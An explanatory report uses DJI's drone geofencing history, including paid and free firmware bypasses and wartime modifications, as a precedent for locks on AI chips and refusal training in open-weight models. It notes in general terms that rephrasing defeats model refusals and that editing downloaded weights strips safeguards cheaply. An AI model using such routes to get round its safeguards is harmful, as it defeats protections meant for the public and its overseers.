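# Consumer drone safeguards as a precedent for safeguards on AI chips and open-weight models

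## How drone limits, chip security features and refusal training work

A vendor-controlled limit is a restriction that a maker builds into a product and can maintain, change or withdraw after the sale. DJI, a Chinese company and the largest maker of consumer drones, began adding such limits in 2013, programming its aircraft to stay away from airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced the hard blocks in the United States with warnings.

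AI chips and open-weight models raise a similar design problem, because their makers also hand them to people who may want to remove the limits. Some US lawmakers and researchers want exported AI chips to include security features that would let officials locate a chip or would stop it from working for unauthorized users. AI developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but several of them publish models as files that anyone can download and alter.

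### The drone geofence

A geofence is a software boundary on a map. A device checks its position against the boundary and either stops at it or gives a warning. DJI's drones get their position from GPS satellites and compare it with a map of no-fly zones (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*).

DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* gives the shapes of those zones. A Restricted Zone, where DJI allows no flight, covers the runway with a rectangle 1.2 km wide that extends 3 km past each end. Altitude Zones spread outwards from the rectangle's corners and cap flight height at 60 metres close to the rectangle and 150 metres further out. In an oval Authorization Zone, the aircraft stays grounded until the user unlocks the zone through a verified account. The Enhanced Warning Zone is a 2 km ring around that oval, where the user only has to press "Confirm".

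The aircraft will not take off inside a Restricted Zone. If it approaches one from outside, it slows down and hovers at the boundary, and the pilot cannot move it further in with the control sticks. It can enter an Altitude Zone if it is below the zone's ceiling, but it cannot climb past that ceiling.

Separately from the zones, the owner sets a maximum height and a maximum distance that apply everywhere and together form a cylinder around the take-off point. On the Mavic Pro, a folding consumer model, DJI let owners raise the height limit in the app to at most 500 metres. According to DJI's (2021) manual for another model, the Air 2S, zones, distance limits and height limits work together when a satellite navigation signal is available, but only height can be limited without one. An aircraft that enters a Restricted Zone without a signal lands once the signal returns.

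Some pilots have good reasons to fly near a runway, so DJI lets them apply to unlock restricted zones. DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), a guide for software developers, describes the procedure. The user registers an account and applies to DJI for a licence. The app downloads the licence from DJI's server and sends it to the aircraft whose serial number is on the licence. Once the user activates the licence, the aircraft can take off in the unlocked zone while the licence is valid.

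Licences were easier to get for some zones than for others. In 2015 a phone number and a credit card were enough for some areas. Restricted Zones needed manual approval from DJI, according to *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page from DroneDeploy, whose mapping app flies DJI aircraft. The app itself imposes no restrictions, but it controls the aircraft through DJI's software kit, which checks DJI's database and blocks unapproved take-offs. Public safety agencies also had to ask DJI for approval, and a Colorado state page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, gives them a model letter to send. DJI conceded in January 2025 that a pilot with instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could still have to wait for a DJI reviewer.

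### AI chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Data centres link thousands of them. NVIDIA, an American company, is the best-known designer.

The US government treats these chips as a security matter because advanced AI depends on them and could support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the design of biological weapons, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Department of Commerce imposed broad limits on exports to China in October 2022 and has tightened them several times since. Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres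 anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China.

Controls of this kind apply at the point of sale. After that, CNAS notes, neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to know who holds a chip. Moving an exported chip to a country or user that its licence does not allow is called diversion. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviewed, stresses that such totals are uncertain because investigators know only about the diversion they have detected.

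Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security or governance features inside an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs a device and enforces its built-in limits). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists location verification and offline licensing among four key types. These two affect the chip's owner in quite different ways.

### Reporting and blocking

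Location verification means any method of checking where an exported chip is. In the version CNAS describes, a landmark server at a known location exchanges a brief signal with the chip, and the delay before the reply puts an upper bound on the distance between them. This can show that a chip is outside China without revealing its exact position. The chip keeps working whatever the result. Feldgoise says the benefits are leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, and he calls the size of any deterrent effect unknowable.

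The counterpart for drones is Remote ID, a US rule requiring them to broadcast their identity and position in flight, which DJI compares to a license plate. The rule does not prevent a drone from taking off. Owners can also switch off the broadcast on drones under 250 grams, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025).

Under offline licensing, a chip needs an active licence, which it uses up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or turns off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a related design, remote enforcement, in which a co-processor on the chip requires a continuing supply of signed certificates from another party. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the closest equivalent to a drone geofence, a chip that enters a restricted mode whenever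 it cannot confirm, by contacting a trusted landmark, that it is in a permitted location.

The two kinds of feature can share most of their machinery. That last paper points out that whoever runs the landmarks could shut down a particular chip by not answering it, and it suggests anonymous signals, or landmarks under several governments, as partial remedies. The same exchange of signals can therefore serve either purpose, depending on what the device does when a check fails. DJI's aircraft mostly defaulted to allowing flight, so they did not enforce horizontal fences without a satellite fix. A chip under offline licensing defaults to restricting use. This makes the restriction harder to evade by cutting a connection, but it also means that a fault at the licensor, or a stolen key, could stop lawful customers' machines.

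NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to remote shutdown, likening it to a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with monitoring software that customers run knowingly and by choice. The objection is strong against mechanisms that block a chip from working. It is weaker against a chip that only answers a timing signal, because an attacker who subverted that system could falsify or expose locations but could not use it to turn anything off. The main US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

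A third approach is to warn users and leave the decision to them. DJI's zones in the United States have worked this way since January 2025, and the company now maintains that its geofence was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with DJI's description of Restricted Zones, where the aircraft would not take off. Its claim that regulators never required geofencing is better supported.

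### Open weights and refusal training

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) compares them to knobs and dials that determine how the model processes information. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's computers, and users send and receive text. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released open-weight models. They include capable, current models. *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News) reports that researchers see China's embrace of open-weight models as closing the capability gap with the United States.

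Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Large numbers of workers show the model when and how to refuse, and training adjusts its weights until it usually does. The knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the weights. According to WXXI News, even models running on a company's own servers answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones, and clever phrasing can get a model to answer a request it had refused.

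A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks what it recognises as dangerous. This works because every message has to pass through the filter. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home doesn't get the filter, because it isn't part of the weights. If the developer supplies one as an extra file, the user can leave it out without any skill.

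A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is stored as numbers in a file that the user can edit. Tampering, which means altering a model's weights or internal activity so that its safeguards stop working, has become quick and cheap, according to WXXI News. The developer also cannot see how people use the downloaded copies.

### Three places where a limit can be enforced

These safeguards differ most in where the enforcement happens.

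Users cannot change a limit that runs on the vendor's server. They can try to get past it with misleading inputs, as they do with chatbots, but the vendor can fix it for everyone at once.

A limit can also be built into the user's device and controlled with a key that only the vendor holds. The device accepts only software or licences that carry the vendor's digital signature, which the owner cannot produce. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones, works in a similar way, and CNAS calls it highly reliable. But owners have the hardware in hand and can take their time looking for a flaw. CNAS cautions that such commercial features are not usually designed to withstand well-resourced attackers with physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that operating licences added to current AI chips through firmware are very unlikely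 to be secure against states. The vendor's fixes also take effect only after the device receives them. DJI (2025) explained that its January 2025 change reached American pilots when they connected the app to the internet and pressed "Update".

The remaining possibility is a limit on a device the user fully controls. The user can remove the limit by changing the file, without having to get past any key or lock, and the vendor cannot recall copies already downloaded.

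| Safeguard | Effect | Place of enforcement | Can the vendor change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and filters in a hosted model | Blocks | Vendor's server | Yes, at once |
| DJI geofence before the change to warnings | Blocks | Device, with licences that only DJI issues | Yes, through updates |
| Chip location verification | Reports | Secret key in the chip, checked by an outside server | Partly: the server at once, the chip through updates |
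| Offline licensing or location restriction on a chip | Blocks | Device, under the licensor's key | Yes, through licences and updates |
| Refusal training in an open-weight model | Blocks | User's own machine | Only in future releases |

Location verification fits the scheme least well. It depends on keeping a secret safe inside a chip that a smuggler may own, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack to extract it. But the outside server can at least detect when a chip stops responding. Refusal training shows how much it matters where a safeguard is kept, because the same training counts as a server-side limit in a hosted model and as an editable file in an open one. The drone geofence therefore resembles the chip proposals more than it resembles safeguards on open-weight models.

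### What one case can establish about another

People in this field readily draw on precedents. In 2015 the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argued that an orderly public process should decide which areas are geofenced, and extended the point to any bureaucratic rules encoded in widely distributed technology. That lesson is easy to apply to other technologies because it concerns who should set the rules. Predictions about whether a limit will hold are harder to apply because they depend on how a drone works.

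NVIDIA cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities, as proof that built-in controls fail. Researchers found serious flaws in the device. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that Clipper was designed to let officials read private messages, whereas location checks decrypt nothing and send their data to companies, which notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This answers the objection about surveillance, but it would not justify a remote shutdown, which shares Clipper's damaging feature of a secret, held by someone else, that can unlock or disable every device at once.

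DJI's record shows that a company can install a limit on a mass-market product without a legal mandate and later remove it. One product from one maker is not enough to estimate the probability that a chip lock would fail, and hobbyists differ from smuggling networks in money, skill and motive. The record can help explain why the drone limits turned out as they did, but whether the same mechanism is present in chips or models needs separate evidence.

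Some of that evidence comes from case records, such as company announcements and press reports. These establish that an event happened and when, but they miss unnoticed bypasses (changes that let users escape a limit without the vendor's permission). Field measurements of actual flights can give rates, but a difference between drones with and without a geofence may come from the people who fly them. Legal texts set out what a company must do but provide little evidence of whether it complies.

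For chips, most of the evidence is engineering analysis of what a design could withstand if its assumptions hold, done before any determined opponent has tried to break it. Laboratory tests on open-weight models go further because researchers attack the safeguard. A safeguard's failure in these tests is more informative than its success, since the next attacker may use a method the researchers did not try. Outside the laboratory, researchers can count downloads and altered copies of models already in circulation, but download counts don't show how people used the models.

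## The record of DJI's flight limits, 2013 to 2025

Between DJI's first no-fly zones in 2013 and its switch to warnings in January 2025, users learned to remove the limits and DJI tried to stop them. Most dates in the table come from announcements and press reports, so some events may have happened earlier than listed.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crashes at the White House, 26 January 2015 | DJI announces a Washington no-fly zone, 28 January 2015 | 2 days |
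| Announcement of the Washington zone | DJI asks owners to return to the older firmware, 6 February 2015 | 9 days |
| DJI announces its wider GEO system, 17 November 2015 | GEO reaches the standard app, early July 2016 | About 7½ months |
| GEO reaches the standard app | Press reports that a Russian firm sells bypasses, 21 June 2017 | About 11½ months |
| Report on the Russian firm | Press reports free copies and DJI's patch, 9 July 2017 | 18 days |
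| Report of the patch | Modifiers say that old firmware defeats it, 1 August 2017 | 23 days |
| Report of the patch | DJI drops the hard blocks in the United States, 13 January 2025 | About 7½ years |

### A "mandatory" update that owners could decline

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, told Hollister in *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* that DJI was the first company to sell a drone in electronics shops, where anyone could buy one and be flying half an hour later. Regulators had no rules ready, he said, so DJI introduced the zones to fill the gap. The zones began on some models and later became standard, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

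On 26 January 2015 a DJI Phantom, a small four-rotor drone, crashed in the White House grounds. The pilot was a government employee who had reportedly been drinking (Kedmey, 2015, *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash*). Two days later DJI announced new firmware for three Phantom 2 models, with a no-fly zone reaching 25 km from the centre of Washington (sUAS News, 2015, *DJI Announces Mandatory Firmware Update*). DJI also planned to extend its zones to more than 10,000 airports and to stop flights across national borders.

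DJI called the update mandatory, but most owners could decline it. Kedmey reports that owners who declined would only miss later features. The update also did not cover the Inspire 1 or the larger Spreadwings aircraft. DJI confirmed the omission to Newsshooter (2015), which guessed that the company expected professional pilots to follow the rules anyway.

On 6 February, eleven days after the crash, DJI withdrew the update and asked Phantom 2 owners to return from version 3.10 to version 3.08, according to The Next Web. It cited "a small number of reported issues" and did not publicly identify the no-fly zone as the cause. But version 3.10 had introduced the Washington zone, so owners who followed DJI's advice lost it.

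Six days later, in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) compared the zones to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on music and films, and expected the zones to fail in all the same ways. Users did break the limits, as he expected. His comparison is less useful for judging the limits' value to owners who never tried to break them, who were the people DJI said it was designing for.

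### A larger map with easier exits

DJI announced its second system, Geospatial Environment Online (GEO), on 17 November 2015. Leswing recounts that drones flew close to airliners at John F. Kennedy Airport over three days that August, prompting an alert from the Department of Homeland Security. GEO added prisons and power plants to the map and could send pilots temporary restrictions for forest fires, stadium events and official travel.

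The same system also made many of the limits easier to lift. DJI (2015) announced that a user with a verified account could unlock an Authorization Zone without showing a permit, and that customers would be able to fly in more places than before. Users remained responsible for whether their flights were lawful. Only the most sensitive places, such as Washington, had no unlock function. Unlocks could be traced, because DJI's verification partner could give investigators the card or phone number behind an unlock if legally compelled.

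Brendan Schulman, then DJI's vice president of policy and legal affairs, led the development of GEO. He said that "strict geofencing is the wrong approach" in most instances. DJI argued against any legal mandate because it had found authorised operators already at work in almost every area that seemed a good candidate for a geofence.

DJI had promised GEO for December. According to its release of 31 December, it launched a public test version that day for two models in North America and Europe. RoboticsTomorrow's *DJI GO App Now Includes GEO Geofencing System* (2016) reports that the finished system reached the standard app in July 2016. Until then, customers had to seek out the test app and install new firmware to use GEO.

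### The contest over firmware in 2017

By June 2017 a small Russian online business called Coptersafe was selling bypasses for several DJI models. Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* describes two kinds, downloadable software and circuit boards that customers added to the aircraft. The report came out on 21 June, according to *DJI’s Safety Efforts Being Thwarted by Commercial Hacking Company* (Braasch, 2017), which was written the next day. According to IBTimes UK, prices ranged from $200 for lifting the Mavic's 500-metre height limit to $550 for a Phantom board that also removed the no-fly zones and the speed limit.

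Neowin's *DJI updates its drones to defend against Russian software* says Coptersafe had been selling modifications for "quite some time". The first working bypass therefore predates the press coverage, and the zones went unbroken for at most the roughly four years between the first zones and the June report.

Pilots could already avoid some of the limits for free by asking DJI for an exemption or, on some models, by switching off satellite positioning. Switching it off also disabled useful functions such as automatic return to the take-off point, which Coptersafe's customers kept. Coptersafe's products also worked where DJI granted no exemptions, including directly above a runway.

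Coptersafe's spokesman told Vice that the idea came from his aerial filming company, where DJI's zones had blocked flights that local authorities had approved. He praised DJI's efforts on safety but thought the limits should follow local law. His account is self-serving, since he was selling a bypass, but it matches what DJI had said in 2015 about authorised operators in almost every candidate zone. A map that blocks lawful flights gives operators with no dangerous purpose a reason to pay for a bypass.

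Some pilots doubted that the products worked and were raising money to test them. Kevin Finisterre, a drone hacker who had ordered from the firm, vouched for it. He said that much simpler methods existed, but declined to share them. He also said that most pilots wanted a tool they could click on or pay for. So bypasses had not spread just because pilots knew they were possible, and the packaged product mattered because it removed the need for skill.

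By 9 July, other hackers had worked out how Coptersafe's software functioned and released it for free, according to SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). Instructions circulated on video sites and forums. The SiliconANGLE report appeared 18 days after the one in Vice, though the free release may have come earlier in that period. Coptersafe had spent much longer developing and selling the original.

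DJI had already issued new firmware, and any drone with the vulnerable version would update itself once it connected to the internet, Neowin reported. DJI also removed the vulnerable versions from its servers so that owners could no longer download them there. On 1 August it said publicly that it would keep patching without further announcement and that its warranty would not cover damage caused by modifications.

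One of the modifiers told Murison (2017), in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, that the update had come out weeks earlier and that his group had been "hacking along ever since". DJI had removed the older firmware files, but people outside the company had kept them, and the modifiers could reinstall the firmware from widely available copies. This boast from a small, skilled group is good evidence that the patch did not stop them, but weak evidence of how it affected an ordinary owner who had followed a video once and then let the drone update.

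By October, according to an excerpt from a later post shown beneath Murison's article, DJI was developing an "amicable relationship" with the hackers it had been fighting and was going to pay thousands of dollars to people who had found flaws in its products. DJI also asked the hackers not to discuss the details.

### What DJI's countermeasures depended on

Drones had to connect to the internet to receive automatic updates. DJI had known about this weakness since the launch of GEO, when it told customers who flew without a connection that it was still "working on an approach" for them. Owners could also keep the old firmware by keeping the drone offline. In 2016 DJI advertised automatic updates with temporary restrictions around wildfires, but Welsh conceded to Hollister in 2025 that temporary restrictions were even less reliable than permanent ones, because many pilots never connected in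 time to receive them.

Withdrawing the old firmware could fully block access only if DJI was the only source. It stopped latecomers who looked for the files on the company's site, but other people already had copies, and one person willing to share could supply everyone else.

DJI could also build its newer controls into newer aircraft. GEO launched on the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1, and the company expected to include it in later generations. The launch did not include the Phantom 2, whose owners had received the Washington zone and then been asked to remove it. This approach improves over time as owners replace old drones that break, but DJI could not speed that up without taking working aircraft away from customers.

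The warranty threat mattered to even fewer people. It could worry the owner of a new, expensive drone, but it meant little to someone who expected to repair or lose the aircraft.

These measures therefore worked best on the people who least wanted to escape them. DJI more or less accepted this. Christian Struwe, its head of public policy in Europe, told Vice that the safety systems were meant for "the average responsible person". By that standard, a patch could succeed without stopping the modifiers, as long as bypassing the limits remained too inconvenient for careless pilots. The free release of Coptersafe's software threatened to make it easy enough for them.

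### Wartime workarounds and resale

Soldiers had far stronger reasons to remove the limits, and the money and organisation to do it. DJI stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but both armies continued to fly its drones. Buyers usually got them through third parties and reprogrammed them, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. DJI could refuse to sell to a customer, but it had no control over a drone that someone else had already bought in a shop abroad.

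The best-documented modification is a Russian firmware called "1001". A volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, released it in the summer of 2023 for the Mavic 3, a DJI model that both sides used widely. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware lifted the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, allowed flight without satellite positioning, and turned off the identification signal that lets detection equipment find a DJI drone. Users could not undo the installation.

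The group chose not to publish the firmware. It installed "1001" through service centres, each with a special laptop that received new versions from the group's servers. Shakirov thinks the volunteers wanted to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainian forces, though he notes occasional reports of leaks. After removing DJI's controls, the group controlled distribution of its own firmware through a system that, like DJI's, depended on a central server.

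In July 2025 attackers broke into those servers, put a false message on the laptops and shut the system down. Nobody claimed responsibility. The group told its service centres to disconnect and said the firmware was intact. Shakirov estimated that each day of the pause could hold back 500 to 560 modifications, but other altered firmware was available, so the supply did not stop altogether.

His estimate rests on the group's own totals, which rose quickly:

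| Date of claim | Drones the group said it had modified |
|---|---|
| Early August 2024 | More than 90,000 |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 |
| End of May 2025 | 250,000 |

Nobody outside the group has confirmed any of these numbers. Samuel Bendett, an expert on the Russian military, doubted the first of them, and DroneXL (2024) reported that no independent check was possible. Shakirov considers the totals believable because, with more than 400 service centres, they imply only one or two drones per centre per day. That calculation shows that the network could have done the work but not that it did, and the group had an obvious interest in reporting large numbers. The firmware's existence, its functions and the disruption of July 2025 are better established than the totals.

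Much of the fighting also involves drones that never had a geofence. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism, lists racing drones alongside DJI's Mavics among the consumer aircraft that have become weapons in Ukraine. Hobbyists often build racing drones from separately bought parts, which leaves no single manufacturer who could add a map of forbidden zones, send a patch or refuse an unlock request. Even a perfect lock on DJI's products would not have prevented the use of these drones.

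### DJI drops the hard blocks

DJI first replaced hard blocks with warnings in Europe. The change began in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and in several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France, where official digital maps of restricted airspace already met technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and DJI scheduled the remaining EU countries for January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025.

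In both places DJI replaced its own map with official data. The old map had followed an international standard for the airspace around airports, and DJI said that it did not always match the FAA's zones, so it could block pilots where the FAA allowed flight. DJI could have fixed this by correcting the map and keeping the blocks, so the mismatch does not explain why it removed them.

The volume of unlock requests is a stronger reason. Welsh told the Associated Press that DJI had processed more than a million in the previous year and that staff had to review each one, according to The Independent's *US airports face an increasing collision risk as drone use spikes*. That is about 2,700 a day. Welsh told Hollister that DJI tried to answer within an hour and that the burden was growing "exponentially". He denied that saving money was ever a focus of the decision.

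Pilots also lost work because of delays. About half of the urban area in the United States lies in controlled airspace, Welsh said, so a roof inspection could need permission from the FAA and then from DJI. The FAA's permission might last only a short time, and if it expired before DJI gave its own, the pilot could lose the job.

Emergency services had the most sympathetic case against the flight limits. Wayne Baker, DJI's director of public safety integration, gave the example of searching for a missing autistic child in bad weather. DJI had created a special programme for such agencies, but problems still arose when pilots worked outside their usual area or changed accounts. Baker had no example of a delay that had led to death, injury or serious damage when asked for one, as DroneXL (2025) also noted, but he thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

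DJI argued on principle that pilots, not manufacturers, are responsible for where they fly. Welsh compared a drone to a Cessna, a light aircraft that does not physically stop its pilot from entering forbidden airspace. But an aeroplane pilot needs training before flying alone, and the original zones were for people who had just bought a drone and might not have that training.

Welsh also said that bypassing the zones had always been easy for anyone with bad intentions, and that the zones were "never going to stop a bad actor". This is consistent with what DJI told Vice in 2017. His account is a reason to expect little from geofences against attackers, but it has no bearing on how many accidental flights they prevented.

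DJI considered keeping hard blocks around the most sensitive sites but decided against it because they would still have taken responsibility away from the operator. The work of handling unlock requests cannot have been the main obstacle at these sites, since the 2015 design did not let users unlock them. DJI's case for removing the blocks around the White House and similar sites therefore depends on the principle that the operator should be responsible.

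### What regulators had asked for

The FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", according to *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* reports that the FAA gave The Verge the same answer. Welsh said regulators had not asked DJI to remove the zones either. He described informal conversations with them and said most requests for removal came from government users whom the zones had blocked.

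DJI treats the lack of a mandate as a sign that regulators preferred other methods, such as training and Remote ID. Hollister suggested to Welsh that regulators may instead have never acted because the largest maker already had geofences. Welsh replied that it would make no sense to accept unrestricted French or American drones and see a danger only in DJI's. His reply shows that relying on one company would have been poor policy, but regulators may have done it anyway. DJI had also argued against a mandate in 2015, so it could hardly claim ten years later that the lack of one proved geofencing unnecessary.

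The lack of a rule also left DJI at a disadvantage. Welsh told the Associated Press that no other manufacturer enabled geofencing. DJI was paying for a review service and annoying its customers to provide a safety benefit that went mostly to others. Welsh compared DJI to a car brand that stopped owners from driving to places they had permission to enter, and thought drivers would switch brands or complain loudly.

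Some people suspected a political motive. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, points out that the announcement came ten days after the Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones. A separate law would keep DJI's new products out of the country from December 2025 unless a security agency cleared them. DJI denied any connection and said that it had planned the change months earlier and delayed it to make sure it worked. The European rollout began a year before the American one and followed the same pattern, which supports DJI's account. It is harder to judge from outside whether politics influenced the choice of date within January.

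Brendan Schulman, who had built GEO and since left DJI, criticised the decision the day after it took effect. Engadget reports that he wrote of "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety" when it followed a risk-based approach. His main concern was pilots who know little about airspace rules. His criticism is consistent with his position in 2015, when he opposed a legal mandate and strict blocks in most places, but designed a system that stopped pilots by default and let them continue if they took responsibility. DJI's new design instead lets pilots proceed after a warning.

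DJI answered that the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but its post gave no figures. Schulman's posts, as Engadget quotes them, did not cite specific studies either. Welsh stressed determined offenders and professionals delayed by the blocks, while Schulman stressed uninformed pilots, on whom a block and a warning may have quite different effects.

A collision in Los Angeles days before the announcement made the argument more heated. A small DJI drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the wildfires and grounded the plane for several days. The drone's pilot had launched it to look at fire damage, lost sight of it after about 1.5 miles, and later pleaded guilty to a federal charge. The hard blocks were still in force at the time, so their removal cannot have caused the accident.

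Accounts differ on whether a geofence could have prevented it. Moore reports that the aircraft's route that day appeared to stay outside the temporary restrictions, but according to court records cited by the Associated Press, the FAA had restricted drone flights in the area. DJI had used a zone over the fires that pilots could unlock themselves, because firefighters also needed to fly there. The drone was light enough to be exempt from Remote ID, so when the January change removed the geofence, aircraft of this size had no compulsory broadcast to replace it.

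### Whether DJI removed more protection than the bypasses did

DJI's own decision probably removed the limits from many more civilian drones in the United States than bypasses did. The FAA estimates that Americans operate more than a million drones, and one estimate cited by Hunterbrook gives DJI 90% of the global consumer market. If only half of the American drones were DJI models that received the update, about 500,000 aircraft lost their hard blocks. That many bypasses would have cost $100 million at Coptersafe's lowest price, and nothing reported about that small online business suggests sales that large. The free copies could have spread more widely, but users still had to find them, install them and avoid the next automatic update.

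The change was also easier to accept than any bypass. It came from DJI, was free, left the warranty intact and took one press of a button, so even pilots who would never have installed Russian software had no reason to refuse it.

The loss of protection depends not only on the number of unrestricted drones but also on how often each one enters airspace where it could do harm. People who go to the trouble of a bypass are more likely to want to fly in a restricted area than the average owner, who may never go near one. If, for illustration, 10,000 Americans had used a bypass and 500,000 had received DJI's update, each modified drone would have to make fifty times as many dangerous flights as an updated one for the bypasses to do equal damage. That ratio seems high, but nobody has measured the real one. Updated drones also still display warnings, which presumably turn some pilots back.

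The unlock system complicates the comparison further. Each of the million requests came from somebody who had been blocked and asked DJI to lift the block. Many of the flights were lawful, so letting them proceed without a review does little to reduce safety. The requests also suggest that asking permission was a common response to a block, even when bypasses were available. But the published total doesn't show how many people asked, because one pilot can file many requests, and it doesn't separate the United States from other countries.

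DJI's decision hardly mattered on the battlefield. Russian volunteers were removing the limits well before January 2025, and the American update did not apply to drones at the front. Modification and resale removed whatever protection DJI's design and sales policy had offered there.

Bypasses could still have contributed to the withdrawal by persuading DJI that hard blocks were not worth the effort. Welsh mentioned how easily people could get around them. But DJI kept the blocks for about seven and a half years after the 2017 contest, and its detailed explanations are mostly about unlock requests, delayed customers and competitors without geofences. The burden of running the system is therefore a more likely cause than defeat by hackers, though nearly all the evidence about DJI's reasons comes from DJI.

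The largest gap in the record is the number of modified drones. Coptersafe's spokesman did not give Vice a sales figure, and sales would not include copies that users shared for free. The only large totals come from the "1001" group, which has reasons to exaggerate and whose figures cover drones used in a war. Press reports also tend to cover bypasses that somebody advertised or boasted about. Flights that a geofence prevented leave even less evidence, so the disagreement between Schulman and DJI depends on measurements of where drones actually fly.

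## Field measurements of drone flights with and without geofencing

Most measurements of where consumer drones fly near American airports come from a group at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Its early studies used AeroScope, a receiver that DJI built to intercept the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller. AeroScope logs the drone's serial number, position and altitude, but does not detect other makes. The researchers could therefore compare how owners of geofenced drones behaved in different kinds of zone, but they had no control group of drones without a geofence.

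### Blocks and warnings in Tampa and Daytona Beach

For *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (2019), Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues put a receiver on a commercial building in Tampa for 19 days in February and March 2018. After discarding unusable logs, they plotted the remaining 258 detections of 77 drones on DJI's map.

| DJI zone | What the pilot needed in order to fly | Detections inside |
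|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Approval from DJI | 0 |
| Authorization | A verified account | 2 |
| Enhanced Warning | One confirmation in the app | 129 |
| Warning | Nothing | 227 |

The zones overlap, so a detection can count in more than one row. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a geofence protects an area only if it restricts the flight in some way.

The firmware is a reasonable explanation for this pattern, but the locations of the zones could also account for some of it. Restricted Zones mostly cover airports and other guarded sites, where few people live, and the largest group of flights in Tampa took place near single-family homes. The researchers counted flights in each type of zone without adjusting for its area or population, so the zero in the top row could mean that the block stopped people or that hardly anyone tried to fly there.

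Wallace and colleagues infer that the pilots of those 129 flights saw a warning and flew anyway. This is weaker evidence against warnings than it appears, because a pilot who saw the warning and decided not to fly would have left no flight to count. The remaining flights would look the same even if warnings had turned back half of all pilots.

Altitude gives a comparison that depends less on where people live. In Tampa, 47 flights (18%) went above the general legal limit of 400 feet, which DJI's firmware let owners exceed. The highest reached 1,606 feet, just under the firmware's cap of 1,640 feet (500 metres). This is what one would expect if the cap worked, but a single flight is weak evidence.

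The group ran a similar study at Daytona Beach over 13 days in May 2018. According to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*, the group recorded 192 flights by 73 drones, 6.8% of them above 400 feet. One drone was at 90 feet, within a quarter of a nautical mile of a runway's approach path, seconds after a plane had probably descended through that height.

The receiver detected several drones within one nautical mile of the airport. DJI's geofence may have kept two of them from flying, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots. The receiver could have detected them on the ground, since the Tampa receiver logged 50 detections with a maximum altitude of zero. If the two drones did stay on the ground, they are the closest these studies come to a direct record of a blocked flight. Other drones flew inside a zone where DJI required proof of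 FAA permission, and Ryan Wallace, the lead researcher, told AOPA that his team did not know how they were able to.

AOPA had also reviewed DJI's map and found that it blocked some areas for no safety benefit while leaving others exposed. In October 2018 DJI announced that it would replace the circles around major airports with shapes that follow the runway approaches. The two studies from earlier that year therefore tested a cruder geofence than the one DJI later withdrew.

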